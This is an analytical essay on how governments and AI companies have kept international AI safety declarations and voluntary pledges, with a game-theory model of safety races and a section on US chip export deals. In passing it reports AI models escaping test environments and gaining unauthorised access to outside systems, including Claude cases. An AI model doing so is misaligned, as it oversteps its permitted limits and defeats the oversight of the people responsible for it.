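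The leaders also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because governments have accepted inspections. The Call created no agency and set no capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. It is better understood as an appeal to governments that have not signed than as a set of promises among the signatories.

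### What followed from the promises

The British government began building its AI safety institute before the Bletchley Declaration. In early 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute, as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The United States launched its own institute in November 2023, the month of the summit, but President Biden had already signed an executive order on AI safety at the end of October. The declaration called on states only to develop "relevant public sector capability". The summit may have hurried both governments by giving them a date for announcements, but their decisions can't be credited to the declaration.

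It may deserve more credit in Japan, Canada and South Korea, which announced plans for institutes afterwards. South Korea was about to host the next summit and would have looked odd without an institute. This resembles the copying that Goodman and Jinks call acculturation.

The British and US institutes continued to exist, but the declarations did little to keep their missions fixed when governments or priorities changed. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

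The international network of AI safety institutes is more likely to have resulted from a declaration. In a statement attached to the Seoul Declaration, governments said they intended to link their institutes, and six months later the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were the EU and nine countries, all of which except Kenya had signed at Seoul. Some cooperation would probably have happened anyway, because the British and American institutes had agreed to work together on testing in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. But the summit probably made the network larger and led it to form sooner.

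Governments gave up little by joining the network, since it can't give orders to them or to companies. It has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But the Paris Call's signatories want to use it to make test results easier to compare between countries. So an early promise that required little of governments created a body they could later give more work, which is the kind of progress Abbott and Snidal expect from soft agreements.

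Governments at the Bletchley summit also agreed to support a review of the science, a commitment recorded in the host's summary rather than the declaration. The review became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The summit clearly caused the report, but the promise was easy to keep because the British government provided most of the support and other governments mainly had to nominate an expert.

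It is harder to show that the report changed what governments did. The Paris summit took place less than two weeks after the first full edition was published, and its final statement barely addressed the dangers the report described. Ministers may need longer to absorb a long scientific review, and the ozone negotiators took years to act on theirs. Even so, the report didn't stop governments from losing interest in AI safety in 2025.

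Shared testing began with a smaller agreement at Bletchley, where the ten countries that would later sign the Seoul Declaration, the EU and several leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models. China did not join. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Members of the network also tested the same model to learn why their results differed. Several institutes were still working together on tests in August 2025, according to Kraus.

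The Seoul Declaration probably contributed to the joint tests of a single model, because the network organised them. Tests before release depended more on the companies. The leading American developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 to allow outside testing, and they could decide how much access to give. The governments at Bletchley did not promise to block a model that did badly in testing.

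Looking only at promises that led to something makes the declarations seem more effective than they were. The day after the Seoul Declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI and to develop proposals before the next summit. China was again absent. The Paris statement set no such thresholds, and in November 2026 the Paris Call still contained no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Governments had let the promise drop. Setting up a network or writing a report takes staff and some money, but a threshold might have forced a government to stop one of its own companies from releasing a product.

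### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two most important governments, also acted outside these texts. After President Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. US documents have since often used the term for what others call AI, including ordinary systems that are not considered smarter than people.

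By early December it was unclear whether the November exchange had taken place or whether either government had used the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again in November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Bessent later told the television network CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster.

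An unwritten understanding lacks the public text that Chayes and Chayes valued, so either government could later say it had understood the promise differently. The 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons was also brief, but the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

The word "involved" is also vague, and Bessent's description doesn't clearly define which decisions humans must make. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer has to approve each one, the officer is involved in every decision but has only a minute to make it, and may end up approving whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands.

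Strict compliance would slow down both sides. Liao says the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies, and a serious human check would take away some of that speed. The United States would lose time too, most obviously in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. Under a loose reading, though, the United States would give up almost nothing, because Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

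If only one military kept a strict version of the rule, it might be slower in a war. Neither side could easily see what the other's software was doing, so a breach might go unnoticed until the fighting started. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma with very poor monitoring, and an oral promise does little to change it.

The incident channel requires smaller concessions. A government that reports an incident reveals something about its models or about weaknesses in its computer networks. The United States might have to reveal more at first, since several of the incidents made public in 2026 involved American companies. China would have to give up some secrecy about what its own developers can do. But each government can choose what to report, so it gives up very little by having the channel.

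The United States and China could both gain from a communication channel in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The two countries have a mixed record with such channels. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

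Neither step limits what the two countries' companies can train or release. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that ambitious joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in global competition. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government is willing to sign declarations that serve its industrial aims. That November, for example, it agreed on the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

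### ASEAN's voluntary guide

Southeast Asia's common approach to AI has even less legal force than the region's treaty on haze. In February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which is mainly for companies that build or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and explains how a company might decide how closely a person should supervise a system. A supplement on generative AI followed in 2025. Governments don't have to pass laws or report on what they have done, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

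National rules give a rough idea of the ASEAN guide's influence. Singapore's conduct matches the guide very well, but the guide didn't cause this, since ASEAN borrowed heavily from a framework that Singapore published in 2019. Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023, two months before ministers endorsed the guide.

Malaysia is a more promising case. In September 2024 it published its own voluntary guidelines, with seven principles much like those in ASEAN's guide. The guide may have influenced them, although UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had already circulated similar lists.

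Vietnam went furthest when its parliament passed a binding AI law in December 2025. The law places stricter duties on riskier systems, similar to the EU's approach. ASEAN hadn't asked for such a law, and no ASEAN body would have objected if Vietnam had done nothing. The strictest rules in the region therefore seem to reflect Vietnam's own plans and the EU's example more than ASEAN's guide.

ASEAN's members also disagree about which wider declarations to support. Five of the eleven endorsed the New Delhi Declaration: Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore. Only Singapore backed the Call for Control at its launch, and no member appears on either version of the Paris Call's list. Malaysia, which hosts many of the region's new data centres, is missing from all three.

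ASEAN normally makes decisions by consensus, so Singapore, with its well-staffed AI agencies, has to agree on a text with much poorer members such as Laos. This favours advice that any government can accept. In October 2025 ASEAN leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network, which could help members that have few experts of their own, but there would still be no one able to penalise a breach.

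The guide's weakness has probably done little harm to frontier AI safety so far, because the most advanced developers are outside Southeast Asia. The region's data centres matter more, because a member that stopped checking who was renting large amounts of computing power could weaken safeguards for everyone. The guide hardly covers these checks. A government that wanted Southeast Asian states to carry them out would need a separate agreement with each state, or something to offer in return.

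### Empty promises or a first step

Critics argue that declarations let governments look active while companies keep making the important decisions. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, said the Paris Call was too weak. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. Their main criticism was that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Most of the declarations depend on the same kind of voluntary restraint.

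Kraus also argues that governments quickly lost interest in safety. In 2023 the Group of Seven rich democracies produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered dangers such as biological threats, but their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus blames this partly on the Trump administration, and also on lobbying and the fear of falling behind, but he notes that France had begun to oppose strict rules in 2023, before Trump's return. If the early declarations had made concern about AI risk a habit, that concern should have survived these pressures better.

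The defenders include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI risk for years. He told the news agency AFP that the New Delhi commitments might not be very substantial, but that the most important thing was that governments were making any. He wants them to build binding rules on these voluntary commitments. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, likewise welcomed the Call for Control as a reason to explore creating an institution that could verify commitments.

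The sequence of texts gives Russell's view some support, because later negotiators could start from what earlier ones had agreed. At Bletchley, governments promised research and more meetings. Three years later, a smaller group promised to publish test results, in a text that cites both the Call for Control and the safety commitments companies made at Seoul.

But there is another explanation for the later texts, which is that recent incidents probably did more than the Bletchley Declaration to bring safety back to the agenda in 2026. The leaders behind the Call for Control wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. And as the promises became more specific, the United States and China, whose support is critical to any principle about frontier models, stopped signing.

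The most important binding rules so far did not come from these declarations. The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission first proposed it in 2021, more than two years before Bletchley. It applies in a region whose strong institutions can fine companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, a claim many of the scientists calling for a new body would dispute.

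A binding promise doesn't necessarily require states to change what they do. The United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, but Kraus notes that it had sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The Paris Call's promise to publish test results has no legal force, but it would require some governments to do something new. It should also be easy to check, since anyone can see whether the results have appeared, though the signatories set no date for publishing them.

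## How AI companies have kept voluntary safety pledges

A government that promises to test frontier AI models usually needs a company to give its testers access, and if no law compels the company to do so, the government can only ask. In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, leading developers published their safety policies at the British technology secretary's request, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also suggested that each company say in advance how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to slow or pause its work.

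A promise between governments can depend on promises made by companies. If Britain assures Japan that new models will be tested before release, Japan has to trust both the British government and the developers that offered Britain access. Even if Britain is sincere, it could break its promise because a developer changed its mind. Developers also compete with one another, so they face much the same temptation to break their promises as rival states do.

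### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept the promises.

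Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording. A company earned a point for each one if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept it, and nothing otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

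| Promise | What the companies had shown by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outsiders | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every listed type of risk |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | All 16 belonged to a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared private information with the US government |
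| Protect unreleased model weights | The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | The average score was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | The average score was 92 percent, though half the companies made no models that produce either |
| Report what models can and can't do | All 16 described their models' capabilities, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses |
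| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough power |
| Apply AI to major problems and prepare the public for it | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues report in the published abstract that the average score across all the promises was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple lowest with 13. One passage in the full text gives the average for weight security as 22.9 percent instead of 17. That can't be right, because in the same passage 11 companies score zero and none scores above two-thirds, which would keep the average below 21 percent.

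A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well without telling anyone, and might have good reason to, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues scored undisclosed compliance as zero anyway, because the companies had made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. They point out that for each part of the weights promise, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on these companies would find hidden compliance little more reassuring than none.

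The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Companies that produced no audio or images got full marks for helping people recognise such content. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because it belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. The original promises were often too vague to score in any other way, since almost anything could count as work on "advancing privacy", for example.

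The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September averaged about 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the promises required. Von Stein similarly found that the states that signed the IMF treaty were often the ones that had already changed.

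Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, was another strong predictor of a company's score. The six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies about 41 percent. But all six members were also among the seven first signatories, so the two patterns mostly describe the same companies. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, which is closer to the later signatories. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024, so its score does little to separate the two explanations.

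The study measures compliance, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to keep a pledge, partly so that outsiders can see whether the companies changed anything.

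### The promises made at Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more demanding set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't reduce the risks enough.

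METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, the same number it had counted in March. The twelve included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those without a published framework.

The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit, when a missing document would have been most embarrassing. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and released the final version that August. This timing is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, although the effect was on publishing documents. METR's count shows which companies wrote down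 a limit, but companies choose their own limits, and the count doesn't show whether they would stop on reaching them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made that kind of promise before the Seoul summit. In September 2023 it published a policy that divided AI models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to resume only when the safeguards caught up.

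The policy did influence Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model under stricter safeguards, including filters on dangerous questions and tighter protection of the weights. But about a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by some of its own employees. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening a requirement just before having to meet it.

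In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

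Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told *Time* that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, dancould grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close behind. If the promise lapses then, it will rarely require anything.

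Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do little good. It may be in a stag hunt, willing to hold back if its rivals do too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since repeatedly called for AI development to slow down, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). This is consistent with a stag hunt, but a company that never meant to stop could make the same call, since it requires nothing of the company until the others agree.

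Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a government that had relied on its pledge when making promises to other states would have had no way to enforce the pledge. Anthropic had made the promise in public and had built much of its reputation on safety, but it still withdrew the promise within two and a half years. No regulator had to approve the change.

### Why a pledge needs a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why a promise like Anthropic's is hard to keep and what might make it easier. In the model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost *c*, or skips them and works *s* times as fast. The teams share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed.

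Suppose *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. If both teams are safe, each gets half of 4 and loses 1, for a payoff of 1. If only one is safe, the unsafe team does 1.5/2.5 of the work and gets 2.4. The safe team gets the remaining 1.6 and loses 1, for a payoff of 0.6. If neither is safe, each gets 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
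| **A is unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1.4 by skipping precautions, whatever B does. If A has pledged to be safe, a penalty of more than 1.4 for breaking the pledge makes keeping it the better choice. But neither team has a reason to make the pledge in this single round, because each gets 2 if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe.

The full model supplies a reason by adding a prize for winning the race and a risk of disaster. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the race takes about 100 rounds of work and the prize is 10,000. Two safe teams split the prize, so each gets 50 a round from it plus the 1 from the table, for a total of 51. A team that skips precautions finishes sooner but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

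If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, two unsafe teams average 38.5 each per round, less than the 51 each would get if both were safe. But an unsafe team racing a safe one gets 76.2, and the safe team gets only 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both teams skip precautions.

A pledge can solve this problem if it binds only when both teams make it. A careful team promises to be safe if its rival promises the same, and it races if the rival refuses. In the model, the rival can then expect a payoff of 38.5 if it refuses, or get 51 if it makes the pledge and keeps it. It could also make the pledge and cheat, so there has to be a penalty, which in the model slows the cheater down. The other team can impose the penalty by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside body such as the EU can impose it.

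Han and colleagues simulate a population of teams that tend to copy whoever is doing best. They find that pledges backed by penalties lead to good outcomes in every kind of short race they studied. They prefer such pledges to punishing all unsafe work because teams that never pledged go unpunished. They argue that in a race with little danger, compulsory precautions would only delay useful inventions.

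Under its original pledge, Anthropic resembled the team that stays safe whatever its rival does and gets 0.6. Its new policy is closer to the conditional pledge, except that no rival has agreed to anything and there is no penalty for cheating.

The model leaves out a lot that matters for frontier AI. With the numbers above, both teams are better off skipping precautions whenever the chance of disaster is below about a third. That threshold seems far too high for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, and it results from assuming that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If the disaster could also harm millions of bystanders, society would want precautions at a much lower risk. The model also assumes that teams can see when a rival has cheated and can then slow it down. A real company often can't see inside a rival's data centre and has no power to slow the rival's engineers.

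### Two pledges from late 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came closer to a joint pledge because the leaders of six competing companies signed it together: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

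The controls have to cover models that break into computer systems without permission. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing facts when no law forces them to, though they may do so partly because they expect the victims to find out.

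The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which nobody was assigned to check. But each company hires its own auditor. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. A foreign government would learn little from an audit that only the board had read.

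*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force also told developers in October to report incidents. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and set minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

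LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says it is unknown what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one. The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump described it as morally binding. In the race model's terms, the six companies have made the pledge together but have not agreed on a penalty.

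The six companies may keep this pledge anyway, because it requires fairly little. A large company can afford an auditor, and none of the six falls behind the others if they all hire one. The accord doesn't require anyone to stop training a model. Chinese developers didn't sign it, so a promise to stop would have brought back the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its own promise.

The Dumfries House Principles, launched in London on 4 December 2026, require even less. King Charles III had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then organised confidential talks to draft the text. According to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*, the ten principles call for rigorous testing before release and for people to keep responsibility for decisions such as whether to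 kill someone or convict them of a crime. They also support international "red lines", for example on AI that could help make biological weapons. Another principle, quoted by The National, is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

Nobody checks whether companies follow the principles. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the drafters did not intend them as a system of regulation. Reports differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that the companies helped draft the text and agreed to it but that none formally signed. A signature would make little practical difference because the text imposes no duties.

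The principles might still be useful to governments later, because companies that helped write a principle would find it awkward to oppose a treaty that contained it. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement that November, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. That agreement would have to define the red lines, provide a way to detect breaches and set consequences for crossing them, because the principles do not. Several companies also signed the Paris Call, which lacks the same provisions.

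### The EU's code and the law behind it

The EU has instead tied a voluntary pledge to legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties.

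A company that signs the code can prove that it complies with the Act by following the code, while one that refuses has to prove it some other way and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The reward for signing is less paperwork and less legal uncertainty. Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

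The code also requires more verification than the other pledges. A company that signs its safety chapter must give the Commission its safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. It must also protect the models' weights, report serious incidents, and in most cases let independent experts test the models. A public authority therefore sees the evidence even when the company has good reason to hide it from everyone else. That would solve much of the problem Wang and colleagues had with weight security.

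OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code, especially the section on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the EU's AI Act required. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

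The signatures suggest that a modest reward is enough for companies that don't have to change much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing probably required little new from them. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the reward changed their conduct. xAI's choice is more informative. It could sign the chapters separately, and it gave up the easier proof of compliance wherever it could not accept the conditions.

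The reward wasn't enough to persuade Meta to sign. In terms of the earlier inequality, Meta thought *C*, the burden of following the code, was greater than *R*, the value of easier proof. A larger reward might have persuaded it. But the EU needed Meta's signature less than it would have for a pledge with no law behind it, because the Act applies to Meta's models in Europe either way. A company that refused the White House accord, by contrast, would have escaped all of its requirements.

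It is too early to say whether the companies that signed the code keep it better than they kept their earlier pledges, because the Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026. The arrangement also depends on the EU having a market that developers don't want to lose and an institution that can fine them, which few governments have. If a country with neither adopted the same code, Meta would have little reason to care whether Meta itself had signed.

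## Access to AI chips as a reward: what it has bought

The EU offered less paperwork to companies that signed its code, a benefit Meta didn't need. Any company that trains large AI models does need advanced chips, and the US government has a say over most of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips therefore has few alternatives.

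American law also covers chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can control a chip made abroad with American technology or software. The chip stays under US control even after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). The United States can therefore block a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Saudi data centre.

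AI chips should make a strong reward, because buyers value them highly and a giver can hand them out in batches. But a threat to withhold them is harder to believe, because American chip companies lose money whenever Washington refuses a licence, and some American officials worry that a disappointed customer will turn to China's Huawei.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most systematic plan for rationing chips in January 2025, a week before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, on terms that depended on how much Washington trusted the destination country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose buyers would not have needed individual licences. Officials would have refused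 licences by default for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Most other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap.

The White House put the cap on advanced chips at about 50,000 per country. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with Washington's, so the extra chips were a material inducement to sign.

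Companies could avoid the caps by joining an approved data centre programme, which the rule based on a 2024 programme. American and allied companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. Companies from the middle group could get approval for particular places, up to a set scale. Both kinds of company had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency.

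The rule measured computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

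Whether this was a reward depended on the buyer's country. Companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, so a clear route to approval was an improvement for them. Swiss and Polish companies had been buying chips freely, and the rule would have capped their purchases before offering ways around the cap.

Nobody found out how well the incentives worked. In May 2025, after the chip industry and allies protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

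### Deals in the Gulf

The United States had already begun to make separate deals in the Gulf. The first involved G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that technology sold to it would end up in China. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and would remove the Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. They also signed a binding agreement, developed with the American and UAE governments, on trade controls, security and "responsible AI".

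G42's break with Chinese suppliers is one of the clearest examples of chip access changing what a foreign company did, because G42 had been moving closer to them and had to give up investments to comply. The chips came later. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Microsoft ran its own data centres, so an American company did much of the day-to-day checking.

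President Trump agreed the outline of much larger sales when he toured the Gulf in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. The UAE promised to prevent the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers, bring its security rules closer to Washington's, and pay for American data centres at least as large as its own. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Washington had issued the first licences under the deal after the UAE settled plans to match the spending dollar for dollar.

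In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal, so Washington was still withholding most of the reward.

The UAE then got much better terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule effective 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can do the same in the UAE, as can their subsidiaries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep their status after that, they must become American companies or apply to BIS for approval. Other Emirati companies can also apply,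 and BIS will consider how well they have followed export rules.

BIS said it made the change partly because the UAE had helped the United States against Iran, including during the strikes that began in February 2026, and had invested heavily in America. It also praised the UAE's export controls, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. Much of this seems to reward the UAE for what it had already done. Such a reward can encourage other governments to behave in the same way, but it gives the UAE less reason to do anything new. The expiry date for G42 and Core42 gives those two companies a stronger incentive than the government has.

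The rule also promised favourable review for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. Nothing public shows that the investment influenced the decision. But if other governments think it did, they may decide that business favours will get them chips faster than tightening their export controls.

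### Did the Gulf states bargain together?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a six-member regional body, but they negotiated separately. They also competed, because both want to be the region's centre for AI. The UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November.

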